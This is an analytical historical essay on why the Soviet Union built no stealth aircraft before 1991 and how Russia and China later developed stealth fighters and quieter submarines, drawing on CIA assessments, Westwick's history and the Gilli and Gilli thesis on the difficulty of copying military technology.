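Japan shows that a country could catch up with American chipmakers. By the early 1980s Soviet buyers were going there, among other places, for silicon, chips and chipmaking machines. Japanese firms had a large commercial market and could trade freely with the United States. Making chips was hard for everyone, but much of the Soviet Union's extra difficulty came from its own economy and the Western embargo.

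## 1962 to 1991: why the Soviet Union built no stealth aircraft

The Soviet Union used thousands of copies of American computers, but it never fielded a stealth aircraft. Stealth aircraft return such weak radar echoes that air defences can usually detect them only at short range. The first, the American F-117, became operational in October 1983, according to Defense News' *30 years stealth technology a game changer* (2016). When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, more than eight years later, it had nothing comparable in service and the American lead was still growing. The length of that lead is not enough to tell whether Soviet engineers had tried to end it.

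### How an aircraft hides from radar

A radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. Engineers describe the strength of an aircraft's echo by its radar cross-section. In *Stealth*, a paper for the US Air War College, Kacena (1995) describes the cross-section as the apparent area of a perfectly reflecting sphere that would return the same energy. The cross-section can differ greatly from the aircraft's physical size, because a small but efficient reflector can return as much energy as a very large sphere. It also changes with the radar's frequency and the angle from which the waves arrive.

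Designers can shrink the cross-section through shape or materials. A flat metal panel tilted away from the radar sends most of the wave off in another direction, as a tilted mirror does with light. Special coatings absorb part of the wave, but they add weight and work better at some frequencies than others. The historian Peter Westwick concludes that shape mattered more. His *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021) also reports that the American stealth programme, which began in 1974, aimed for a tenfold cut in the distance at which Soviet radars could detect an aircraft.

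That target was far more ambitious than it sounds. The radar wave spreads out on its way to the aircraft, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. Each trip weakens the signal by the square of the distance, so the echo weakens by the fourth power. Detection range therefore grows only with the fourth root of the cross-section:

R ∝ σ^(1/4)

Here R is the greatest range at which a radar can detect the aircraft, and σ is the cross-section. Cutting R tenfold requires cutting σ by 10 to the fourth power, or 10,000 times. For a radar that can detect an ordinary aircraft at 400 kilometres, the formula gives these results:

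| Cut in cross-section | Detection range (km) | Area the radar still covers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100% |
| 10 times | 225 | 32% |
| 100 times | 126 | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 71 | 3% |
| 10,000 times | 40 | 1% |

Cutting an aircraft's radar cross-section a thousandfold divides the range at which radar can detect it by less than six. The same cut in a submarine's sound divides the range at which it can be heard by about 32, because the sound travels only from the submarine to the listener, while a radar signal has to reach the aircraft and return. Coating existing aircraft shortens the detection range only modestly, and a large reduction requires a new design.

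### A Soviet theory in American hands

Part of the mathematics for such a design came from Moscow, where Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, published his work openly. His *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962) gave a method for calculating how radio waves scatter from metal objects much larger than the wavelength.

When a radar wave strikes metal, it drives electric currents across the surface, and those currents produce the echo. The usual method of calculation, called physical optics, treated every point on the side facing the radar as part of an endless flat sheet, and assumed that no current flowed on the far side. This could give poor results for objects with sharp edges. Ufimtsev split the current into two parts:

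j = j⁰ + j¹

The first part, j⁰, is the flat-sheet current. The second, j¹, is the extra current that edges and bends cause, and it usually matters only within about a wavelength of them. To find the echo from this extra current, Ufimtsev compared each edge with the edge of an infinite wedge, a shape for which physicists already had an exact solution. Where necessary, he also accounted for waves that leave one edge and scatter again at another.

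In some cases, the extra current is the main source of the echo. The theory was so useful for stealth because once a designer has tilted the panels so that their reflections miss the radar, the edges produce much of the remaining echo.

The US Air Force translated the book in 1971. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret Skunk Works design group, later credited it with "the idea that redefined aerial warfare", according to The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth*. *Physical theory of diffraction*, from the American engineering society IEEE, also gives the book a central role at Lockheed, which built the F-117. But Westwick thinks it mattered most at Northrop, which built the B-2 stealth bomber.

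Ufimtsev's book shows that the Soviet Union had the basic theory, but calling stealth a Soviet invention goes too far. The book deals with strips, discs, cylinders and cones, which are much simpler than an aircraft. American physicists had also studied radar scattering since the 1950s, and Ufimtsev read their unclassified papers. According to *Visible-Invisible* (2022), a history by the Russian state arms company Rostec, his ideas went no further in the Soviet Union.

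### What else the Americans needed

Westwick's history is the best source for the view that stealth was hard to copy, because most of what he describes was not in any book. From the 1950s the US Air Force paid for research on radar scattering, much of it at universities in Michigan and Ohio. It built the RATSCAT test range at White Sands, New Mexico, where antennas could measure very faint echoes from model aircraft. Northrop set up its own radar physics group in the early 1960s. By the early 1970s the aerospace firms had libraries of computer programs for estimating the echo from a given shape.

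The shapes that worked best against radar often flew badly. Some were so unstable that a human pilot could not react fast enough to control them. Fly-by-wire solved this by having a computer read the flight sensors and constantly adjust the controls. NASA and the air force had supported research on it for more than a decade before the stealth programme needed it.

Factories then had to build the surfaces to tolerances that aircraft makers had never achieved. The radar-absorbing materials changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. Both firms kept designers and production workers in the same building so that workers could tell designers which parts they could not make.

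After two decades of research, the aircraft came quickly. Lockheed flew its small prototype, Have Blue, 20 months after signing the contract. *Stealth*, a short history by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, dates that flight to the end of 1977. The F-117 took 31 months from contract to first flight. The whole effort, from 1974 to an operational aircraft, took nine years.

A Soviet programme would have needed much of the same preparation. But Westwick describes what American firms had, which is only indirect evidence of what Soviet engineers lacked. His case is strongest on computers, because Soviet machines were an estimated five to 15 years behind. With that lag, Soviet designers would have had the equivalent of Lockheed's 1975 computers between about 1980 and 1990. Weaker computers could have seriously delayed a Soviet design begun in the 1970s, but they would have been less of an obstacle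 to one begun ten years later.

American opinions about what Soviet factories could not do are less reliable. Kelly Johnson, who founded the Skunk Works, said the Soviets could not have built its SR-71 spy plane even with the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium. But they had launched the titanium-hulled Alfa submarine in 1969.

The Americans also nearly missed the opportunity. Johnson and other Lockheed veterans insisted that aerodynamics should come before radar physics, and their insistence had blocked earlier work on stealth. Skunk Works managers refused to pay for a key experiment, and the project survived because a manager elsewhere in the company found the money. Northrop gave its aerodynamics experts more say over its first design, and lost the contest that led to the F-117.

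Soviet institutions would have made it less likely that anyone would take up Ufimtsev's theory. He worked for the Defence Ministry, while the aircraft design bureaus belonged to a separate industrial ministry, and large innovations usually began only after the leadership ordered them. In the United States, the push for stealth came from mid-level technical managers at the Pentagon, who had the expertise to see its promise and some money to spend on it. The Soviet Union might therefore have left the theory unused even if nobody there ever decided against stealth and its engineers could have built the aircraft.

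### What Moscow knew

The Soviets learned of the American programme by 1975, within a year of its first studies, from trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*. They had little reason to start a crash programme in response to reports of design studies, since the Americans themselves did not yet know that stealth would work. The Pentagon moved the project to its highest level of secrecy in 1976, and Have Blue did not fly until 1977. That the Soviets did little for years is therefore weaker evidence for the choice explanation than the early date suggests.

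Moscow had a much better reason to pursue stealth after August 1980, when the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, publicly confirmed that the American programme existed. At about that time William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, said annual funding was 100 times what it had been when the programme accelerated in 1977, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue*. Soviet specialists were following the programme. In March 1983 a Soviet air defence journal described it and reported a $7.3 billion contract for Northrop's bomber, in an article that the CIA kept in translation. A Soviet book, Stepanov's *Antiradar Camouflage*, covered ways of measuring and reducing radar cross-section and described the American RATSCAT test range.

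The CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984) is the most useful American assessment. The agency's analysts felt "certain" that the Soviets had no stealth programme in the 1970s, meaning one that combined shaping and absorbing materials to give an aircraft a truly low radar cross-section. They judged from Soviet publications that the two countries understood the theory about equally well. The Soviets had put absorbing materials on submarines, missile warheads and aircraft for 20 years, but the results did not match the best American work.

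The agency had reason to be less certain. It warned in the same assessment that a new Soviet programme could be well advanced before the United States noticed it, and an older programme might have gone unnoticed in the same way. The finding about theory is more secure because the analysts could read the Soviet papers.

Soviet planners could also know that stealth existed without knowing how well it worked. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 5 square metres to one millionth of a square metre. Because detection range varies with the fourth root of cross-section, a given radar would detect the bomber 47 times farther away at the highest estimate than at the lowest. Planners who trusted the high estimates could reasonably have thought that their existing defences were nearly good enough.

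### How much Moscow needed stealth

The two countries had very different uses for an aircraft that could evade radar. In a nuclear war, American bombers would have had to fly through the largest air defence system in the world. In the RAND paper *Soviet Strategic Air Defense*, Quinlivan (1989) counted more than half a million people and over 2,000 interceptors in the Soviet air defence service, about six interceptors for every bomber in the US Strategic Air Command. Missile batteries surrounded every major Soviet city.

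Soviet bombers faced much weaker air defences than American bombers did. The United States gave up any serious attempt to defend itself against air attack once Soviet missiles could destroy its cities anyway, and the Soviet Union relied mainly on those missiles. A Soviet B-2 would have been an expensive way to get past defences that barely existed. This is good evidence for the choice explanation, because the Soviet Union would have had little reason to build stealth bombers even if they had been easy to build.

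This explanation doesn't apply as well to the F-117, a small aircraft for attacking heavily defended targets. Beginning in the early 1970s, Soviet planners considered the possibility of a war in Europe staying non-nuclear. Soviet aircraft would then have had to attack airfields and headquarters behind NATO's radars and missiles, and stealth would have helped them.

Soviet theorists understood what the new technology could do. In the 1970s they developed the idea of a military-technical revolution, in which sensors would find targets quickly and precise non-nuclear weapons would destroy them. They called this combination a "reconnaissance-strike complex", and Westwick writes that they saw stealth as part of it. American analysts fully recognised the importance of their own weapons only after studying the Soviet reaction. In the 1990s Americans adopted much the same ideas under the name "revolution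 in military affairs".

The most prominent of these thinkers was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov. In an interview quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stealth in the Nick of Time* (1986), he warned of a "qualitative leap" that would make conventional weapons far more destructive. According to the article, he clearly had stealth in mind, although he did not mention it.

The theorists' interest is strong evidence that Soviet doctrine had a place for stealth, but weaker evidence that the military wanted its own stealth aircraft. Ogarkov was largely describing a threat from the United States, and Soviet forces could have used missiles instead of aircraft to deliver precision weapons.

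### Better radar as the Soviet answer

Moscow might sensibly have decided to improve its radars instead of copying stealth aircraft. Quinlivan made this case in 1989, citing the low-flying bomber. By the early 1960s American and British crews were training to fly beneath Soviet radar coverage. The main Soviet anti-aircraft missile probably could not hit anything below 5,000 feet. The Soviet Union responded slowly, with new missiles, linked radars and interceptors that could pick out a target against the ground. The SA-10 missile, which could hit low-flying aircraft, entered service in 1980. Quinlivan called this a thirty-year response, and he saw no reason for Moscow to hurry its response to the B-2 either.

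Waiting was also cheap. Research into detecting stealth aircraft did not require the special manufacturing methods needed to build one, and Quinlivan thought Soviet institutes could probably pay for it out of their ordinary budgets. The expensive part could wait until the United States had deployed the B-2 in numbers, which he noted Congress might never allow. The US Air Force had planned to buy 132 B-2s and eventually got 21.

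Countering stealth with better radar was difficult, though. If an aircraft's radar cross-section falls 10,000-fold, a radar needs 10,000 times the power to regain its old range, other things being equal, or the defender needs about 100 times as many radars to cover the same area. Low-frequency radars help somewhat because they can detect some stealth aircraft from farther away. But they are too imprecise to guide a missile, as Wavell Room's *Moscow’s Perspectives on the Evolution of US Stealth Technology* explains. The B-2 is also designed to have a low cross-section at those frequencies.

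In *Soviet Reactions to Stealth* (1985), which Wavell Room quotes, the CIA expected Soviet air defences to remain vulnerable "for at least the next decade". The 1991 Gulf War seemed to confirm this. On the first night, F-117s attacked Baghdad through working air defences without jamming to protect them, and Iraq shot none down during the war. This was only a partial test, because Iraq's defences were weaker than the Soviet Union's.

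A Serbian missile crew shot down an F-117 in 1999 with old Soviet-built equipment. The crew's low-frequency radar picked up the aircraft at less than 30 kilometres. The crew failed twice to lock on with the more precise radar that guided the missiles, and succeeded on the third attempt, when the aircraft was 13 kilometres away. Russian officials have cited this case ever since as proof that stealth does not work. But as of 2016, that F-117 was still the only stealth aircraft lost in combat, according to Defense News.

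Soviet spending on air defence is weak evidence of whether Moscow could have built its own stealth aircraft. The Soviet Union built most of its air defences before stealth existed, to stop ordinary bombers. Copying the B-2 would not have protected Soviet cities from it, so Moscow needed better defences either way.

Better radars might not have saved money either. The Soviet army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* accused the United States of using stealth for "economic attrition", and American analysts did hope that the new aircraft would force Moscow to buy a new generation of air defences. The Soviet Union would have had to keep its old defences too, since the United States still had hundreds of conventional bombers.

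### The search for a Soviet stealth aircraft

American reports of a Soviet stealth programme became more definite over the 1980s. In 1984, the CIA thought that the Soviets had probably intensified their research early in the decade and that a development programme might already exist. In February 1986, an industry newsletter reported that American satellites had photographed on the ground what "some" analysts thought might be a stealth fighter prototype, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Stealth' Plane Believed Spotted*. By 1988, the CIA believed that the Soviets had "begun a stealth development program", as The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* reports.

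*Stealth Technology*, a later Russian account published by Air Recognition and credited to Rostec, claims that at least two Soviet design bureaus built and tested stealth aircraft. It says a commission then rejected them, supposedly because they were slow and hard to manoeuvre, were still visible to the eye and to some radars, and cost too much. The engine designer Viktor Chepkin recalls in the same text that Soviet specialists studied stealth carefully and decided that a pure stealth aircraft would be useful for only a few kinds of mission.

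If this is true, it is the best evidence for the choice explanation. But the text names neither the bureaus nor the aircraft, and it makes mistakes about better-known events, such as claiming that a Yugoslav fighter shot down the F-117 in 1999. Rostec also owns companies that build Russia's modern combat aircraft, so it would rather say that its predecessors rejected stealth than admit that they couldn't achieve it.

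Chepkin's objections are still reasonable. Lockheed's own engineers had complained that stealth meant sacrificing good aerodynamics, and the Soviet air force had long preferred larger numbers of cheaper aircraft. But his point about cost fits both explanations, since stealth may have looked too expensive partly because Soviet industry would have struggled to build it.

Soviet leaders were still interested in stealth in 1991. That September the defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, said, "Others are far ahead of us, such as the US Stealth technology". He added that the Soviet Union had to keep up its research and even speed it up. Ministers who want money have a reason to exaggerate a rival's lead, and other Soviet officers were still playing down the F-117's success in Iraq. But Shaposhnikov was admitting to a weakness, which would be unlikely if Soviet leaders had confidently decided that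 stealth was not worth having. His wish to speed up the research also implies that some was already under way.

The Soviet Union may have run out of time. Its new weapons usually took nine to 12 years to develop. A stealth aircraft begun in 1981, soon after Brown's announcement, would therefore have entered service between 1990 and 1993, and one begun in 1988 between 1997 and 2000. Even if Moscow had started a serious programme in the 1980s and its engineers had worked at their normal pace, it would probably still have had no stealth aircraft in 1991. The National Interest says the Soviet collapse stalled the work, and Russia did not show a stealth fighter prototype until long afterwards.

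No other country had fielded a stealth aircraft by 1991 either. Several Western countries had begun work on reducing radar cross-sections by 1984, and some had better access to American technology than the Soviet Union did. This suggests that stealth was hard or expensive for everyone, though these countries could also rely on American stealth aircraft instead of building their own.

The Soviet Union's lack of a stealth programme in the 1970s probably reflected choice more than difficulty. Moscow had little use for a bomber that could evade radar, and nobody in its aircraft industry seems to have seen what Ufimtsev's theory made possible. The 1980s are harder to judge because the Soviet Union appears to have started late and then collapsed before anyone could tell how long copying would take.

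### What the archives would have to show

Records of the General Staff and the Military Industrial Commission could settle when the Soviet effort began. The most important document would be a formal order for an aircraft with a very low radar cross-section. An order from the late 1970s followed by years of missed deadlines would be evidence that stealth was difficult to copy. If the General Staff turned down offers from the design bureaus to build such an aircraft, it would be evidence that the Soviet Union chose not to compete.

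The files of Ufimtsev's institute could show whether anyone ever passed his results to the aircraft designers. If nobody did, the Soviet Union missed its first opportunity without ever deciding against stealth. If the lists of Western technology that Soviet industry asked its spies to steal include repeated requests for American scattering programs and absorbing materials, that would mean the aircraft industry wanted stealth but lacked the means to build it.

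If the commission that Air Recognition describes existed, its papers should include cost estimates and radar measurements of the test aircraft. The measurements would be more informative than the commission's stated reasons, because officials might have preferred to call a failed design unnecessary. A radar cross-section a thousandth of a normal fighter's would mean that Soviet engineers had solved much of the problem before the commission turned the aircraft down. If they had only reduced it to a tenth, radars would still have detected the aircraft at more than half the usual distance, and the commission would have been rejecting a design that offered little stealth.

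## 1991 to 2026: what happened when Russia and China tried to build stealth aircraft and quiet submarines

After 1991 Russia and China both set out to build stealth fighters, and both eventually put one into service. Their programmes are a better test of how hard stealth is to copy than the Soviet record, because the Soviet Union may not have seriously tried before the 1980s. Both countries knew the technology worked, because the American F-117 had just proved effective over Iraq.

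By the time Russia and China finished their stealth fighters, the aircraft to match was the American F-22, which entered service in 2005. The F-22 has stealth, engines that let it cruise faster than sound without wasting fuel, and computers that merge the data from its sensors. China's counterpart is the J-20, built by the Chengdu Aircraft Corporation, and Russia's is the Su-57, built by Sukhoi and known during testing as the T-50. Andreas Rupprecht, who writes about Chinese military aviation, said in Hush-Kit's *Everything you always wanted to know about Chinese air power* (2021) that he was convinced the F-22 had been Chengdu's benchmark.

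### How long the fighters took

The J-20 and Su-57 have fairly well-established dates for first flight and entry into service, but not for the start of their programmes. Gilli and Gilli say China launched the J-20 in the late 1990s. The defence website Sandboxx dates formal development to 2008, when Chengdu won a contract to develop its proposal. In *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat*, Gargagliano (2025) counts three decades of work on the Su-57, which would mean a start in the mid-1990s, but Sukhoi did not win the contest to design the aircraft until 2002.

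| | J-20 | Su-57 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest plausible start | Late 1990s | Mid-1990s |
| Government picked the design | 2008 | 2002 |
| First flight | January 2011 | January 2010 |
| Entered service | 2017 | December 2020 |
| Effort time | 9 to about 20 years | 18 to about 25 years |
| Lead of the F-22, if the aircraft are comparable | 12 years | 15 years |
| Number delivered | About 500 by December 2026 | Just over 20 by June 2025 |

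Whether copying saved China time on the J-20 depends on the start date used. Gilli and Gilli count about 20 years from the start of the F-22 project to its entry into service, and a J-20 programme that began in the late 1990s took just as long. But the United States picked Lockheed's design for the F-22 in 1991, and the aircraft entered service 14 years later. The J-20 took nine years from the equivalent Chinese decision, so by this measure China appears to have saved about a third of the time.

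Neither comparison is quite fair. Budget cuts after the Cold War slowed the F-22, so a better-funded American programme might have finished sooner. The J-20 of 2017 also lacked the engines its designers wanted, so China's nine years produced a less complete aircraft.

If China's effort to build a stealth fighter began in 2008, it started three years after the F-22 entered service and took nine years, which together make up the 12-year American lead. If it began in 1997, it started eight years before the F-22 entered service and took 20 years. In either case, most of the lead reflects the time China needed to build the aircraft, whereas much of the American lead in submarine quieting came from a long delay before the competing effort began.

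The American lead over China in stealth aircraft was 34 years if measured from the F-117 instead. For much of that time, China could not compete. *China's Quest for Advanced Military Aviation Technologies*, a study from around the time of the J-20's first flight, still put China about two decades behind the most advanced air forces in developing and producing fighters. Some of that weakness resulted from an earlier choice. Gilli and Gilli note that Beijing gave military aviation less attention than missiles or warships during the Cold War, although poverty and isolation also held it back.

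The number of J-20s is less certain than the dates. Balestrieri's *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (2026) reports that open-source trackers put about 500 in service in December 2026. *China Diperkirakan Punya Lebih 500 Jet Siluman J-20, Lampaui Armada F-35A AS* (2026), from the Indonesian outlet Republika, estimated more than 500 in July. Gargagliano's figure for June 2025 was at most about 300. Unless China built about 200 aircraft in a year, at least one of these estimates is wrong. Even the lowest is well above the 187 F-22s that Balestrieri counts, though the United States had by then moved on to building a newer stealth fighter, the F-35, in much larger numbers.

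### Russia's money and China's engines

Russia had far less money than China. Its economy shrank by roughly 40 per cent in the 1990s, and stealth was expensive even for rich countries. Cheung (2011) observed that Britain, France and Sweden potentially had the technology for a stealth fighter but had decided against one because of the cost, uncertain sales and their existing investment in ordinary fighters.

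The small number of Su-57s fits this explanation, but lack of money can't fully account for it. Moscow ordered 76 in 2019, for delivery by 2028. Deliveries began in December 2020 and had reached just over 20 by June 2025, or between four and five a year. At that pace Russia would have fewer than 40 by the end of 2028, about half the order, even though the government had agreed to buy them all. Gargagliano calls the programme badly delayed and too expensive, but does not separate technical trouble from lack of money. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine also brought sanctions and expensive new demands on its factories, so output since then is a poor guide to what the industry could have done in peacetime.

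Engines are a better test of the two explanations, because Russia and China started from opposite positions. Russia had decades of experience with fighter engines, while China had so little that its J-20 prototypes flew with Russian engines until 2017. The engines China built for its copy of the Russian Su-27 fighter at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the Russian engines. But China had money, and it spent more than $20 billion on engines.

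The engine seems to have been difficult in itself, since neither China's money nor Russia's experience was enough to produce a suitable one in time. When the J-20 entered service, China fitted it with an older, weaker domestic engine as a stopgap. Gargagliano describes the Su-57's engines as belonging to the previous generation and not stealthy. Russia might have finished its engine sooner with China's budget, but the work would still have taken a long time.

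Some of the Su-57's shortcomings may have been deliberate. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, Andrea and Mauro Gilli suggest that its designers may have meant it to fight at close range and avoid long-range combat, where American fighters have a clear advantage. Such an aircraft could manage with less stealth. Gargagliano takes the Su-57's absence from meaningful combat near Ukraine as evidence that it isn't really stealthy, but this evidence is weak because an air force with about 20 of its most expensive fighters would have good reason to keep them out of danger even if they were stealthy.

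### Chinese submarines

China commissioned its first nuclear submarine in 1974. Its second class of nuclear attack submarine, the Type 093, entered service in 2006. In 2009, the US Office of Naval Intelligence ranked it as noisier than the Soviet Victor III of 1978, a class 28 years older.

It is harder to estimate how long China worked on quieting its submarines than how long it worked on the J-20, because China has not disclosed when quieting became a priority. The Type 093 had still not matched the Victor III, so catching up would take more than 32 years of work if quieting was a priority from 1974, or more than 16 if serious work began only in 1990.

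China builds more merchant ships than any other country, yet this did not give it quiet submarines, which supports part of the case that copying was difficult. Gilli and Gilli argue that naval and commercial shipbuilding now have little in common, and report that the most demanding jobs in submarine design require a doctorate and at least ten years' experience. Small dimples where the sonar section joins the rest of the hull can reveal a submarine.

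American officials no longer assume that their lead in undersea warfare will last. *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023), a report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described the lead as longstanding but treated the possibility that China would overtake the United States as serious.

### Why copying may have become harder

Scholars of international relations had generally assumed that a rising power enjoys an "advantage of backwardness" because it can catch up cheaply by using research that others have paid for. According to Gilli and Gilli, this works only if the imitator can acquire the necessary factories, laboratories and skills without much trouble, and if the innovator's knowledge spreads to it fairly quickly. They think both conditions held for the great powers until about the Second World War, and that the growing complexity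 of weapons has since undermined both.

The first condition failed partly because experience in civilian manufacturing no longer prepared companies to make weapons. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce turned the chassis of a luxury car into a successful armoured car, and within a year of starting on aircraft engines it was delivering a very good one. A modern stealth aircraft needs precision that few civilian factories ever attempt. Three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can spoil its radar cross-section. Its software also has to be nearly perfect, and there is far more of it than in older aircraft. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 had 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

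The second condition failed because the knowledge came to be spread across large organisations rather than held in documents or by individuals. A team of 50 engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector from that project could pass on only a fraction of the knowledge behind it. Organisations can also lose such knowledge. When the United States needed to refurbish some nuclear warheads, it could no longer make a material called Fogbank, which it had produced in the 1980s, because few records of the process existed and almost all the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

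This is why Gilli and Gilli expect espionage to save less than it once did. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also recruited former employees of Western aerospace companies and obtained the F-117 that crashed in Serbia. But Mauro Gilli told Gady that stolen designs may be out of date or incomplete, and may not explain how to combine the parts or produce the materials. An engineer can follow a drawing exactly and still ruin a weld by rinsing it with water that contains too much chloroform, and Soviet chipmakers had run into much the same problem.

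### The Dreadnought and the F-22

To test the theory, Gilli and Gilli compared China's attempt to match the F-22 with imperial Germany's attempt to match HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship that entered service in 1906. Dreadnought was faster than older battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them. Gilli and Gilli chose these cases because nearly everything that is supposed to make copying easy favoured China. Its military spending grew about tenfold between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's only doubled between 1890 and 1916. China also had foreign investors, joint ventures and hackers. In Germany, the army competed with the navy for money, and the naval chief, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, opposed more capable battleships because he feared their cost would break up the political coalition behind his fleet.

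German shipyards had known of the idea of an all-big-gun battleship since 1903, but they kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905, and Tirpitz obstructed German research on the turbines that made Britain's Dreadnought fast. Germany nevertheless had comparable ships within three to five years. By 1910–11, German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines, some of them better than British ones. Six inches of armour from the German steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells hit, compared with 2.3 per cent of German shells.

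China took longer than Germany, but Gilli and Gilli overstate the difference. They measure Germany's progress from Dreadnought's arrival, but China's from the start of its programme, several years before the F-22 entered service. If both are measured from when the leader's ship or aircraft entered service, Germany took three to five years and China took 12, between two and four times as long.

China also started further behind than Germany had. Germany already had more than a decade of experience with warships, a steel industry that made better armour plate than Britain's, and an outstanding chemical industry that improved its shells. China in the 1990s could build only Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s. It must have spent some of its extra time catching up to where Germany began, and one comparison cannot show how much of that extra time was due to the F-22's greater complexity.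 The Soviet copy of the B-29 fits the theory somewhat better, since a determined imitator with relevant experience needed only three or four years.

Gilli and Gilli also use price to argue that imitation saves little. They cite an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, against $143 million for an F-22, and put China's saving at 14 to 20 per cent. Those prices imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent, though lower Chinese wages, rather than copying, might explain some of it.

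Their other measure is what it would cost the United States to copy its own aircraft. It stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and a study the US Air Force commissioned in 2017 found that restarting production would cost about $10 billion, a quarter of the total procurement cost for 194 aircraft. That is a lot for a country that had built the aircraft only six years earlier, but it is a poor measure of lost knowledge, because a company that reopens a production line has to buy tools and find suppliers again even if its engineers have forgotten nothing.

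### What other scholars disputed

Gilli and Gilli set out to correct the views of several scholars, including Michael Horowitz, whom they quote as writing that specific technologies are not difficult to copy and that closer ties with commercial industry could make military technology increasingly "lootable". Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in *International Security*, which had published the original article, and the Gillis' answer appeared alongside. The J-20 is a poor test of Horowitz's point about commercial industry, because stealth and supersonic engines have few civilian uses. Even if Gilli and Gilli are right about fighters, a weapon made largely from commercial components might still be easy to copy.

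Another political scientist, Robert Farley, thought the thesis could overturn scholars' long-held belief that the advantage of moving first was shrinking. In *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (The Diplomat, 2019), he wrote that this advantage might be growing instead. But he also objected that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else.

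The Gillis replied that a distant second place showed how slowly stealth had spread. The theory had been in print since 1962, American engineering professors had published technical details since the 1980s, and Russia and China had examined the F-117 that crashed in Serbia. Yet by 2019 no other country had anything to match the F-22 or the B-2 stealth bomber. They added that second place may be worth little, because very small defects can make a stealth aircraft visible.

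The first half of the reply is persuasive, although the European decisions Cheung described show that some capable countries never tried. The second half goes too far. Detection range grows slowly with radar cross-section, so radar can detect an aircraft with ten times the intended cross-section from only 1.8 times as far away, and most of the benefit against air defences would remain. The Gillis have a better case for combat between two stealth fighters, where the one that is easier to detect may be shot at first.

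### The J-20 since 2018

In 2018 Andrea and Mauro Gilli doubted that China's J-20 came anywhere near the F-22. The J-20 had canards, small wings in front of the main ones, which increase the radar cross-section from the front. It also had unstealthy features at the sides and rear, trouble with its flight-control software and no satisfactory engine. Anonymous Chinese sources said Beijing had rushed it into service because of tension in the South China Sea. The aircraft was not yet fully operational.

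China has since shown that it can build the J-20 in quantity. If about 500 have entered service since 2017, production has averaged about 55 a year. That rate would be very difficult to reach if the aircraft still had a prototype's crippling problems. The Soviet Union, by contrast, never produced microchips in the necessary volume.

China's carrier fighters have also improved. In 2018 the Gillis cited the J-15 as further evidence of China's weakness. Its engines had so little power that it could take off from a carrier only with half its fuel or half its missiles, and Chinese media called it a "flopping fish". By December 2026, Balestrieri reports, the carrier Fujian had launched a new stealth fighter, the J-35, by electromagnetic catapult, which made China the second country with a stealth fighter that can operate from carriers.

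Nobody outside China can say with much confidence how stealthy these aircraft are. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, warned that a photograph does not reveal an aircraft's radar cross-section unless it shows an obvious mistake, and they counted the J-20's flaws among these exceptions. A visible canard suggests that the designers gave up some stealth, but its effect on the radar cross-section could be large or small.

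Gargagliano is more dismissive. He thinks the J-20's radar cross-section could plausibly be as large as that of the Super Hornet, an ordinary American naval fighter, and argues that China cannot know whether its aircraft are stealthy because it has no proven stealth aircraft to test its radars against. But he accepts that Chinese engineers can measure a radar cross-section. The Americans had no proven stealth aircraft either when they designed the F-117. They relied on test-range measurements that were good enough.

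China's record on engines is mixed. In 2018 an anonymous source said there was no fundamental solution to the problems with the WS-15, the engine intended for the J-20. China worked around them by improving the interim engine. According to *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth fighters* (Li 2026), a J-20 with domestic engines made its public debut in 2021, and a Chinese commentator says these engines let it cruise faster than sound. Chinese state media have an interest in saying so. But China, which needed Russian engines for its prototypes, no longer depends on them, and that is more progress than the Gillis' account suggested.

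The J-20A, an upgraded version of China's J-20 stealth fighter, flew at a rehearsal for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) traces it to a prototype that appeared in late 2022. That is a fairly quick upgrade for an industry that had never built a stealth aircraft before the J-20.

The Gillis argued that a rising power could not catch up at a fraction of the leader's cost and time, but they did not predict that China would fail. The J-20's price and schedule still broadly support their claim. China overcame particular problems sooner than they expected, probably because Chengdu's workers gained practice with each J-20 they built. That explanation fits the Gillis' own theory, in which such skills develop through experience.

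China has not caught up in everything. In mid-2025 it had no stealth bomber in service, while the United States was already flying three B-21s, the successor to the B-2. Balestrieri writes that Chinese pilots also trail American ones, and China last fought a war in 1979. That makes the J-20 less dangerous in combat and may also slow development, since makers of modern fighters need test pilots with combat experience, according to the Gillis.

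The WS-15 engine remains the clearest case of a problem that money did not solve quickly. In December 2026, 21 years after the F-22 entered service, the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list's *FOTO Analitičari su ovo dugo čekali* (2026) still described the switch to the WS-15 as a key question about the J-20.

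## 2018 to 2026: the lessons for AI that analysts drew from past technology leads

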